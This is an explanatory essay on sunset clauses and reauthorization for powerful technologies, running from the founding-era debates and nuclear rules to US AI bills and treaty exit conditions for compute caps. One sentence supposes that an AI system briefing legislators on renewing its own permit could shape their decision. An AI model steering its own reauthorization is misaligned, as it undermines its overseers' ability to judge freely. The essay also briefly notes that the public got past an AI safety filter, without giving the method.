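# Sunset clauses and periodic reauthorization for transformative technologies

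## What a sunset clause is and what it is meant to keep open

A sunset clause ends a law, power or permission on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. Legislatures have attached such clauses to taxes, bankruptcy codes, surveillance powers and emergency measures, and regulators do something similar when they license a nuclear reactor for a fixed number of years. Sunset clauses are attractive for powerful new technologies because nobody can know at the start how a technology will turn out, and an expiry date lets a legislature agree to it without making that decision permanent.

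A sunset clause is meant to make an authorization revocable, so that the people who gave it can withdraw it in practice as well as in law. A legislature may have the legal right to end an authorization but be unable to do so without intolerable harm, because hospitals or banks have come to depend on the technology.

The term of a permission or restriction is how long it runs before it needs renewal. Reauthorization is the decision to renew it. The default on inaction is the legal result if the expiry date arrives without a decision. A review clause is easy to confuse with a sunset clause but is much weaker, because it only requires re-examining a measure, which stays in force whatever the review finds.

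Suppose that in 2030 a legislature permits companies to fly delivery drones over a city. By 2035, residents are complaining about the noise, the accident figures are worse than anyone forecast, and legislators are evenly split over what to do. Under an ordinary act, the drones keep flying until a majority votes for repeal, which the split prevents. If the act has a review clause, the transport ministry must publish an assessment in 2035, but the drones keep flying even if the assessment is damning. If the act has a five-year sunset clause, the drones stop on the expiry date because the evenly split legislature cannot pass a renewal.

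Laws with expiry dates are much older than the name "sunset." Legal scholar Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) traces them through the American colonies, where by the mid-1770s most legislatures had standing committees to report on temporary laws due for renewal. The name caught on in the 1970s, when about half the American states passed statutes that put regulatory agencies on a schedule of review and termination. That movement faded quickly. The reviews took agencies and committees a good deal of work, and few people could point to clear benefits. Gersen treats those statutes as a small part of temporary legislation, and it is this broader category that matters for technology.

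### What changes when the default changes

Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default. A permanent law continues unless legislators repeal it, and a temporary one expires unless they extend it. This difference would be only a drafting detail if legislative decisions took no time or effort.

To become law in the United States, a bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate, and either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The House, the Senate and the President are veto points, meaning people or bodies whose refusal can block a decision. Repealing a permanent law takes a new law, so its opponents have to get a repeal past every veto point. A law with a sunset clause expires unless a new law renews it, so its opponents only have to block renewal at one veto point. The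 sunset clause therefore makes the power to block help a law's opponents instead of its supporters.

Gersen divides the work of legislating into enactment, which means getting the votes, and maintenance, which means fending off later attempts to amend or repeal the law. A temporary law needs the votes again at every renewal. But its supporters have less defending to do in between, because few opponents will put effort into repealing a three-year law in its second year when they can wait and block its extension. Whether a temporary law takes more work overall than a permanent one depends on the length of the term and how heavily legislators discount the future, and Gersen finds no general answer.

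An expiry date also lowers what a law is worth to those who want it. In Gersen's simplest model, a statute brings an industry a benefit *v* each year, and the industry values a benefit one year away at a fraction *δ* of the same benefit now. A permanent statute that nobody will ever repeal is then worth *v*/(1 − *δ*) today, or $10 million with illustrative figures of $1 million a year and *δ* = 0.9. The same statute with a five-year term and no prospect of renewal is worth about $4.1 million. But if the industry expects renewal to be nearly automatic, the statute is worth most of what a permanent one would be. With a 90 percent chance of renewal every five years (also an illustrative figure, and ignoring lobbying costs), it is worth about $8.7 million.

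A sunset clause makes a law easier to end, but by lowering the stakes it probably also makes the law easier to pass. Gersen notes, on anecdotal evidence only, that opponents find it harder to block a temporary law than an otherwise identical permanent one. A legislature that would have refused a technology outright may well allow it for five years.

A sunset clause also does not determine how long a law lasts. In one of Gersen's examples, Congress passed the first American bankruptcy act in 1800 with a five-year term and repealed it after three years. The English act of 1705 that first let honest bankrupts clear their debts had a three-year term, and Parliament kept extending it until 1732.

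### The First Congress argues about repeal

American politicians saw the problem of veto points before the federal government existed. According to Gersen, James Madison predicted at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 that in doubtful cases legislators would start limiting the duration of laws, so that the laws would need renewal instead of repeal. Two years later, in the new House of Representatives, Madison tried to raise money from import duties. In his April 1789 speech *Import Duties, House of Representatives*, he said he wanted the first measure to be a "temporary expedient", and in May he moved to add an expiry date to the revenue bill.

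The Augusta Chronicle's *Proceedings of Congress*, printed in Georgia that August, reports the arguments on both sides. Madison's supporters held that a perpetual revenue law was incompatible with republican government. They argued that the House was the chamber closest to the voters and had a special responsibility for their money. Without a time limit, the President and one-third of the Senate could prevent repeal at any time, however oppressive the duties became, and would have an independent fund at their disposal. In today's Senate of 100 members, the President and 34 senators would be enough. According to Gersen, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts made the same argument and added that either house could block a repeal by itself.

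A Mr. White based his argument on the drafters' ignorance rather than on power. He said that the bill covered finance, navigation, commerce, manufactures and agriculture, that its drafters were inexperienced, and that it probably contained important mistakes that would become clear only with experience. He saw no reason to make such a law so hard to undo that three separate branches would have to agree.

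Opponents of a time limit made a serious case that creditors would lose their remaining confidence in the Union, which owed large debts, if the revenue behind those debts was due to stop in a few years. They also argued that nobody could choose a sensible term without first calculating what the money was for, which the House could not yet do. A company asked to build a factory on a five-year licence could raise similar objections. A Mr. Jackson replied that public credit came from a government's steady and honest conduct, whatever the term of any one revenue act, and Madison's side won.

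Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina, who thought nearly every statute should have an expiry date, tried again with a new revenue bill in January 1791. The newspaper report *Congress* records his reassurance to creditors that a time limit would leave them no worse off, because a House unjust enough to refuse renewal would not hesitate to repeal. If refusing and repealing were equally easy, however, the clause would not protect taxpayers either. The House can refuse a renewal alone, but a repeal also needs the Senate and either the President's agreement or a very large majority. Tucker's clause therefore made the revenue law easier to end, which helped taxpayers and put creditors at some risk.

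### Hamilton's case for a two-year army

An expiry date offers more than the power to block. The American Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended that limit in Federalist 26, one of the essays he wrote to win ratification. Gersen draws two arguments from the essay. Hamilton expected the limit to force deliberation, because Congress would have to reconsider at least every two years whether to keep an army, and vote on it "in the face of their constituents". He also expected the opposition party to draw public attention to the question whenever it came up, giving the community warning and time to act if the majority meant to overreach.

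Gersen tests this reasoning by comparing two policies that spend the same amount. In the first, a single permanent statute raises the military budget by 10 percent every year. In the second, Congress passes a new one-year statute each year with the same increase. Hamilton's view implies that the one-year statutes are safer, since a coalition working against the public interest would have to hold together year after year. Gersen finds this plausible but far from proven. Hamilton was worried about measures plainly contrary to the public interest, and a later legislature might repeal those even if they were permanent. Temporary laws may also be easier to pass, and legislators may examine a renewal less closely than a new bill. If so, expiry dates could produce more bad law over time.

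Gersen's examples of what Congress does when laws are due to expire are mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers and made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring decisions. Some reauthorizations changed only a statute's expiry date. But Congress also let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992, reworked the Superfund toxic-waste programme extensively when renewing it in 1986, and allowed a ban on certain assault weapons to lapse after ten years. A deadline puts a law back on the agenda, but how closely legislators examine it depends on the politics at the time.

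Gersen favours temporary laws as a response to newly recognised risks mainly because legislators ought to know more when they review a law than they did when they passed it. Evidence accumulates, and any public alarm that drove the original act may have died down. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest with legislators whose votes they will need again. The gain from review is large where the first decision was likely to be wrong and close to nothing where it was likely to be right.

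A five-year trial of a law can mislead legislators about what a permanent version would do, because companies behave differently under a rule they expect to end. They may rush to collect a benefit before it expires, or refuse to make costly changes to meet a requirement that could soon disappear. Gersen points out that both reactions push legislators toward the wrong decision. The rush makes a law look more effective than it is, so legislators extend it when they should drop it, and the reluctance leads them to drop laws they should extend. Legislators can learn more from a temporary law when the useful information comes from outside the trial, such as from scientific research.

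### Jefferson's nineteen years and Madison's reply

In 1789 Madison wanted an expiry date on a revenue law, while Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wanted one on every law. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from a premise he took to be self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy what it yields without using it up. When a man dies, Jefferson reasoned, his land reverts to society, and his children or creditors can take it only under society's rules, not by natural right. So nobody has a natural right to burden the land with debts that outlast him. Otherwise he could use up the land's yield for several generations to come, and the earth would belong to the dead.

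Jefferson then moved from individuals to whole generations. The law can make an heir pay within a society, but there is no such law or judge between one generation and the next. He compared the two generations to independent nations.

Jefferson derived his 19-year limit from a mortality table. He began with an imaginary generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die 34 years later. Such a generation could bind itself for 34 years at age 21 and for one year at age 54. Real generations overlap, so he needed one constant term, and he chose the time it takes half the adults alive at a given moment to die. He took the French naturalist Buffon's record of the ages at which 23,994 people had died and modelled a society with that many births a year. It would have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he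 rounded up to 19 years. Jefferson argued that debts, constitutions and ordinary laws all naturally expired at that point, and that enforcing them any longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

The number depends on the mortality table behind it and would rise if people lived longer, and the threshold of one-half has no natural basis. Jefferson told Madison that nobody seemed ever to have raised the question, but Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, finds that natural-law writers had been saying something similar to his premise since at least the seventeenth century, and that it was a cliché by Jefferson's day.

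Jefferson's answer to one objection has held up better than his arithmetic. The objection was that laws need not expire because each generation can repeal the ones it dislikes. Jefferson replied that the power of repeal "is not an equivalent" because majorities do not always get their way. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions and bribery take hold of the public councils, and every proposal runs into checks. He concluded that a practical man would find a law of limited duration much easier to manage than one that needs a repeal. His argument anticipates Gersen's point about defaults.

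Madison replied on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but raised objections, treating separately constitutions, laws containing commitments that a legislature cannot take back, such as public debts, and ordinary laws. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, that each revision might breed factions that would not otherwise exist, and that a failure to agree in time could leave the country with no government.

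On debts, Madison challenged the premise that the earth belongs to the living. He wrote that nature gives them the earth only in its natural state, and that they owe something for the improvements the dead made to it. A debt incurred to repel a conquest also benefits people not yet born, and he thought the existing American debt might be of this kind. In his view, fairness requires only that the burdens one generation hands down do not exceed the benefits. In *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a Federalist Society video on the exchange, the legal scholar Ilan Wurman applies this argument to the Constitution, which he treats as an improvement that leaves its living beneficiaries in debt to the dead.

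Madison's best practical point concerned ordinary laws, on which most property rights rest. If a legislature failed to renew those laws in time, the rights would vanish, and people who wanted the old distribution back would fight people who wanted a new one. Even before then, the approaching expiry date would depress the value of property, discourage steady work and favour the shrewd over everyone else. Madison granted that, because passing laws is difficult, the power to repeal a law is a weaker check than the chance to reject its renewal. But the same difficulty applies to renewal, so deadlock can end laws that a society wants to keep. Automatic expiry therefore protects against oppression but is a poor protection against anarchy. Gersen thinks Madison exaggerated the instability, but the risk is real, and anyone who designs a sunset clause has to decide which danger is worse in the case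 at hand.

The remaining problem was consent, and Madison saw no solution except tacit assent, the doctrine that people who live under established laws without objecting have in effect agreed to them. Otherwise, he argued, majority rule would collapse too, because it rests on an agreement that people born later never made and that each of them would have to accept expressly on coming of age.

Jefferson and Madison disagreed less than this suggests. Both thought a chance to refuse was worth more than a power to repeal, and Madison said he would be delighted to see Congress adopt Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on a generation tempted to burden its successors. Their letters offer reasonable support for expiry dates on commitments whose burdens fall later. They don't justify a 19-year term for any particular law, and Madison's example of property is a good reason not to let everything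 lapse at once. Neither man shows that the next generation will be able to refuse. Jefferson assumed that once a law expired, the living would be free of it. Madison's tacit assent carries moral weight only if people who objected could have changed something. Both assumptions are harder to sustain when people can no longer do without a technology.

### What makes a technology transformative

Ending the invented drone permit would be annoying but manageable, because vans could carry the parcels again. A transformative technology is one that stops being so easy to give up, usually for several reasons at once. It spreads quickly, so by the first expiry date it is in far more places than legislators had in mind when they set the term. As firms dismiss or retrain the people who used to do the work and other systems connect to the technology, going without it becomes expensive and then dangerous.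 This dependence is a matter of degree, and it can grow even while the law stays the same.

A technology may also change the people who decide whether to renew it. It can affect what voters, legislators, regulators, courts and experts read, who employs them, which skills they keep and what they regard as normal. Cars did some of this over decades, as homes and jobs moved to places only drivers could reach and more voters became drivers. An artificial intelligence system that prepares legislators' briefings, which might include one on renewing its own permit, could do it within a single five-year term.

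## Deciding whether the permission or the restriction expires

Anyone who drafts a sunset clause has to choose whether the permission or the restriction expires, and that choice determines what happens if the legislature deadlocks. In the drone example the permission expired, so the drones had to stop when the legislature deadlocked. Suppose the city had instead banned delivery drones in 2030, with the same five-year term. The same evenly split legislature would fail to renew the ban in 2035, and companies could start flying drones.

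| Law | What happens if nobody acts | Who must assemble a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent permission | The technology stays legal | Opponents of the technology, to repeal the permission |
| Expiring permission | The technology has to stop | Supporters of the technology, to renew the permission |
| Permanent restriction | The technology stays restricted | Supporters of the technology, to repeal the restriction |
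| Expiring restriction | The restriction ends | Opponents of the technology, to renew the restriction |

The choice should depend on whether a mistaken permission or a mistaken restriction would be harder to correct. If a technology could do irreversible damage, it is safer for the permission to expire, because a deadlock then means only going without the technology's benefits until legislators agree. If legislators passed a restriction in alarm and on thin evidence, there is a good case for letting the restriction expire, since they should know more by the time it comes up for renewal. With a powerful new technology, legislators may reasonably fear both mistakes.

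An expiring permission also works only if the technology is illegal without it. American law forbids anyone to run a commercial reactor without a licence, so an operator must stop when its licence ends. Most software is legal unless a statute forbids it. If a legislature "permitted" chatbots for five years, companies could keep offering them in the sixth because they never needed the permission. To create an expiring permission for artificial intelligence, a legislature would have to prohibit some systems and grant temporary exceptions, as proposals in Congress to require approval before release would allow. Most AI laws so far add duties to already legal activity, so their sunset clauses end restrictions.

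### Nuclear rules and genetically modified crops

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025), which licenses American reactors, published its Sunset Rule in December 2025 after President Donald Trump ordered it to put expiry dates on its regulations. The regulations covered by the rule expire on 8 January 2027 unless the commission extends them. Before extending them, it must invite the public to comment on the costs and benefits of keeping them. The commission can grant any number of extensions, each lasting up to five years.

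Trump's order covered all regulations issued under the three main nuclear statutes, but it exempted permitting systems that Congress had authorised and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to act only as far as the law allowed. The commission took "permitting" to include every standard that applies to licence holders and applicants. It must also by law protect public health and safety, so it could not let rules needed for that purpose lapse. Rules that implement government-wide laws, such as the one on freedom of information, also fell outside the order. Together, these exclusions covered the vast majority of the commission's regulations.

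Most of what remained was obsolete or redundant. It included hearing procedures that were last used in the 1970s or never used at all, duplicate record-keeping rules, and certification rules for a uranium enrichment method the industry has abandoned. One group of provisions concerns binding legal interpretations by the commission's general counsel, who had issued only four by 1999 and none since, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*. If these rules lapse, hardly anyone is affected except the staff who maintain them. The commission also decided that any new regulation outside the excluded categories would carry an expiry date no more than five years away.

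The aircraft-impact rule was different because it still affects how companies design reactors. Since 2009 it has required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant. The commission put the rule on the December list, but removed it after objections, in a January notice (Federal Register, 2026). In April the commission restored the expiry date, now 8 April 2027, and answered its critics in *The Sunset Rule* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

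The critics, including the states of Nevada and New York, argued that the 2009 rule makes companies consider an attack while designing the plant, whereas the other regulation that the commission relied on deals mainly with the response afterwards. The commission conceded that the two had slightly different aims, but replied that the 2009 rule had always gone beyond the "adequate protection" that the law demands, and that airport security and stronger cockpit doors had made an attack less likely. It also expects the rule to cost much more for the small and advanced reactors that companies now want to build, so the designers of those reactors have the most to gain from a lapse. The commission acknowledges that some of these designs may have less built-in protection against an aircraft than a large conventional reactor, though it thinks their other safety features make up for at least part of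 this.

Several critics said that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not end the rule without a cost-benefit analysis. The commission agreed and promised a full one before removing the rule. But the sentence it added to the regulation ends the rule in April 2027 unless the commission decides to extend it, and requires public consultation only for an extension. An agency ordinarily has to explain why it is repealing a safety rule, but under this wording the rule could lapse simply because the commission missed the deadline.

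An expiry date does not necessarily make a restriction short. In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially, and parliament has extended it repeatedly, so it has lasted about two decades. The ban allowed research, and the government commissioned a study of the crops, National Research Programme 59. In 2012 its researchers reported that they had found no harm to health or the environment, but parliament extended the ban anyway. Letting the ban lapse would help seed companies and any farmers who wanted the crops, and hurt farmers who sell their food as free of genetic modification. The researchers expected only modest benefits for Swiss farmers, which may be one reason few farmers have pressed for the ban to end. Supporters of the ban needed a majority for each extension, and they could find one because their support did not depend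 mainly on the evidence about safety.

### Sunset clauses in American AI laws and bills

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 requires businesses in some situations to tell customers that they are dealing with generative AI. It also created a state office that can give companies temporary relief from other rules while they test a product. The act was due for repeal in May 2025, but the legislature moved the date to July 2027. The industry has reasons both to let the act lapse, which would end the disclosure duty, and to renew it, which would keep the temporary relief available.

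In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most of their laws regulating AI. Such a bar restricts state governments and gives AI companies more freedom. When it expires, the states regain their powers, so inaction favours people who want more regulation. Gersen's suggestion that an expiry date makes a law easier to pass did not hold in this case. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar, perhaps because ten years seemed almost permanent to senators watching AI change every few months.

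The idea returned with a shorter term in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The override would expire after three years, and states could still regulate how people use AI in the meantime. It would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and federal rules would replace the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for the most advanced models. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" because it would stop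 states from dealing with new harms.

In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would face federal oversight. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, they would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and pay licensed outside auditors to check their compliance. Fines for violating the transparency rules could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, and make it responsible for licensing the auditors.

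Accounts of the draft differ on how much of this would expire. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the transparency duties, the audits, the provisions on the Center and the bar on state laws would all end after three years. In its summary, Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions a sunset only for the bar, although it lists funding for the Center only from 2027 to 2029. Who gains from inaction depends on which version Congress adopts.

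If everything expired together, large developers would lose their federal duties but would again be subject to state laws on AI development. They might end up with more rules than before, and fifty legislatures could add to them, so developers would have a reason to support renewing the whole package. Safety groups would have a harder choice, since some of them might prefer strict state laws to federal audits. They would also have to worry that Congress would renew the bar on state laws and let the audits lapse. If only the bar expired, inaction by Congress would suit safety groups much better, because federal oversight would continue and the states would recover their powers. Developers would then need to assemble a majority in Congress to renew the bar.

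The Cato Institute objects that a three-year life is too short for such an elaborate system, and that any progress could disappear when the political mood changes. The audits would begin a year after enactment and take place twice a year, so Congress would have only about two years of results when it voted on renewal. Cato is wary of heavy regulation, but people who want stricter oversight have at least as much reason to worry, because a company that dislikes the audits would need only one veto point to block their renewal.

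Congress has not passed the draft. In July 2026, House members introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on the draft's provisions for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress could also require federal audits and transparency reports without barring any state laws. If those requirements then expired, large developers would have fewer duties and the states' powers would not change.

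### International limits on AI

When governments restrict a technology by treaty, any state that has to agree to a renewal can block it. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys the exit terms of major weapons and environmental treaties. None of the treaties had specific criteria for ending once they had achieved their purpose. Their drafters had mainly dealt with early withdrawal by individual states.

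The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. When that term ended, its members had to extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods; they could not let it lapse. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons gave up some bargaining power by agreeing, because they could have used further renewals to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

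New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it just before it was due to expire in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Both governments were then free to deploy more weapons without having to announce a withdrawal.

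The difference in terms does not explain everything. Relations between Washington and Moscow had collapsed by 2026, and a government determined to leave a permanent treaty can usually do so. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences and had no end date. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But many governments still refuse to recognise North Korea's withdrawal, and leaving a permanent treaty can do lasting damage to a state's reputation, while letting a treaty expire breaks no promise.

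Finke considers how to end an international cap on the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model. In the scenario, NATO members and China have signed, and some states with much weaker AI industries may stay outside. The signatories cannot switch off each other's AI chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They could relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would effectively end it.

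Finke judges exit conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition can be satisfied only when the signatories have dealt with the risks, even though companies will try to satisfy it on paper and others may try to stop them. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether the signatories have met it. A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves a state a plausible way out when its own view of the risks changes. Precedent matters because governments trust terms that have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from AI.

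| Exit condition in Finke's assessment | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
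| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other effects of AI. It is the only condition with a high rating for accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well. Some of the other ratings are debatable. For example, Finke rates the absence of incidents as easy to verify but notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

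A fixed time limit is an inaccurate condition for ending the cap because the risks may be as large on the expiry date as at the start. Companies that expect the cap to end can also spend its last months preparing for a rush of development, much as they hurry to claim a tax benefit before it expires. Finke still recommends a five-year limit, to allow time to write a better condition. During those years the signatories would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to address AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the signatories could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events.

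Finke borrows the idea of deferring the details from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew what limits to impose. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI advances much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke would impose the limits at once and defer only the conditions for lifting them. The signatories would also learn how the cap affects safety research before settling those conditions. The conditions would need the signatories' acceptance, because the organisation acting alone might choose terms that some governments found too lax or too strict.

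The proposal is weakest if governments still disagree after five years, because the cap ends unless they agree to extend it. A state that wants to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the cap to end. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase, which would remove some veto points. That would help, but it doesn't settle what should happen if the group is also divided. If governments fear AI as they once feared nuclear war, it seems odd for deadlock to end the cap. The best argument for letting it end is that some governments might never sign an agreement that continued without their consent.

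### When a rival stays outside

A government that lets a permission lapse stops only the companies under its jurisdiction. If a rival state continues, the first country loses income and perhaps military strength, and the world gets the technology anyway. The same objection applies to a restriction, and legislators are likely to raise it at every renewal, citing the rival's latest advance. But an expiring restriction at least gives a country a set date to change course.

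Finke answers the objection mainly by including China, the strongest rival, in the agreement. Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead within a year under a cap that left China out, and such an agreement would be hard to defend. The states left outside in Finke's scenario start much further behind, and Finke expects the signatories to press them to join. The signatories would also keep improving their models, because a cap on computing power still allows them to use better data and algorithms.

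The withdrawal clause covers the remaining danger, that a state outside the agreement catches up. Finke imagines such a state acquiring enough chips to train a model at the cap and starting to build a data centre for them. The notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider could start training. The period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey that Finke cites. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave the clause out, because states have used similar clauses in controversial ways.

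This is a reasonable answer when the outsider is weak and its preparations are visible. If the signatories discovered the data centre halfway through construction, four months would be too long. Once one major signatory withdrew, the others would have the same reason to follow, and the agreement could collapse over a threat from a fairly minor state. The clause also does little about a signatory that cheats in secret, which is a serious gap when states comply mainly to protect their reputations. None of this helps a country that restricts its own companies without an agreement. Its legislators have to decide whether the restriction is worth having even if the rival never follows.

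### A condition instead of a date

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and control them, and strong public support for building them. It would have no expiry date, so people who wanted to build superintelligence would first have to persuade scientists and the public.

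A condition has the advantage of tying the ban's length to the reason for it. If safety research goes slowly, the ban lasts longer, and if it goes well, the ban can end sooner than any date a cautious legislature would have picked. But somebody has to decide when the condition is met. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, or which country's public has to agree. Unless a law names a body whose finding lifts the ban, the legislature has to repeal the ban itself, which makes it a permanent restriction with a test for repeal written into it.

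Finke considers giving the decision to a council of experts. Governments might resist, because the council could weigh the risks differently, for instance by caring less about unemployment than they do. A narrower technical test would leave less room for argument, but it could be wrong. Finke describes a 2025 experiment with a filter meant to stop an AI model from helping people do serious harm. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

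An accident-free record is also not enough to decide whether a ban should expire. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an incident on purpose. And if the ban has kept the most powerful systems from being built, a few years without accidents are little evidence of how dangerous those systems would be.

Whether a ban ends on a set date or when a condition is met matters most when the evidence is still unclear. If scientists disagree about the danger on the expiry date and legislators are too divided to renew the ban, development goes ahead. With a condition, the same disagreement keeps the ban in place. That is the better result where a mistake could be irreversible, provided that the law names someone who can lift the ban. Otherwise a useful technology could stay banned long after the danger had passed, because scientists and politicians could not agree that it had.

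## Setting the length of a term

Madison's opponents in 1789 doubted that anyone could yet choose a sensible term for the revenue law. Choosing a term is harder for legislators who permit a new technology, because they cannot yet know what it will do. A short term lets them act sooner on new evidence and gives people less time to become dependent on the technology. A long term gives companies a reason to invest and avoids frequent reviews.

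Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that legislators can find the right length. In theory, a law should expire when it starts to do more harm than good, but nobody can identify that moment in advance. A legislature could instead pass a permanent law and repeal it when the time came. Kysar concedes that repeal may take more effort than letting a law lapse, but points out that choosing a date and renewing the law each time also take work. Frank Fagan, whose 2005 thesis Kysar cites, suggests shorter terms when uncertainty is greater or change is faster, subject to the cost of each review.

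### What an expiry date costs

People who rely on a law with an expiry date have to plan for the chance that it will lapse. General Electric warned investors in its 2007 annual report that a tax provision covering some of its foreign income was due to expire the following year, even though Congress had extended it all four times it had come up for expiry before. Kysar notes that Congress often renews such provisions late and backdates the renewal, so taxpayers keep extra records in case it does. Sometimes Congress leaves a gap, as it did with the federal research tax credit, which companies never received for spending between July 1995 and June 1996.

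The uncertainty matters most for investments that a company cannot undo. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) points out that such investments are especially sensitive to risk. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a factory for a newly permitted technology (all figures are illustrative). The factory would earn $20 million before the permission comes up for renewal and another $200 million if the legislature renews it. The chance of renewal is 50%. Building now yields an expected profit of $20 million. If the company waits for the vote, it has a 50% chance of making $100 million and otherwise loses nothing, for an expected profit of $50 million. The company therefore delays the factory, even though building it now would be profitable on average.

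Shorter terms bring more of these waiting periods. A legislature worried about dependence may not mind, since fewer factories mean fewer people with something to lose at the next renewal. But companies may also put off spending on safety equipment that would take years to pay for itself. And some policies cannot work with an expiry date. Kysar gives the example of a public pension scheme that lapses after ten years, which nobody could use to plan a retirement.

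Each review also takes up the time of legislators and agency staff. Kysar adds that every expiry date gives legislators another opportunity to collect campaign contributions from groups that want a renewal.

For these reasons Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws. It is strongest for laws that Congress made temporary to satisfy its budget rules. Official estimates count the cost of a tax cut only over a set number of years, so a tax cut that ends early looks cheaper. An expiry date chosen for that purpose is unrelated to any question legislators want answered, so they have little reason to review the law when the date arrives, and lobbyists can get it renewed repeatedly. Kysar would relax the presumption for emergencies and experiments. Legislators can tie an emergency law to the emergency, which gives people some idea of when the law will end, and the groups that supported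 it are less likely to stay together once the emergency is over.

A permit for a new technology is largely an experiment, so Kysar's argument allows for an expiry date. But the term has to suit the experiment. If reliable accident figures will take three years to collect, a two-year term leads to a vote on renewal without them.

### Calculating the longest safe term

The economics of keeping a choice open goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to a paper that Claude Henry published the same year. Their problem was whether to do something irreversible, such as developing a piece of wild land, when the later benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces the uncertain future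 with its average and decides at once. Someone who keeps the choice open can decide in the second period, after learning how things have turned out. The gain from doing so is

option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

Here B(1, θ) is the later benefit with development, B(0, θ) is the later benefit without it, θ is what is still unknown, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after θ is known, and the right-hand term is the result of choosing before. The difference cannot be negative, because better information cannot lead to a worse choice on average. Fisher also shows that a company waiting to build a factory is formally in the same position.

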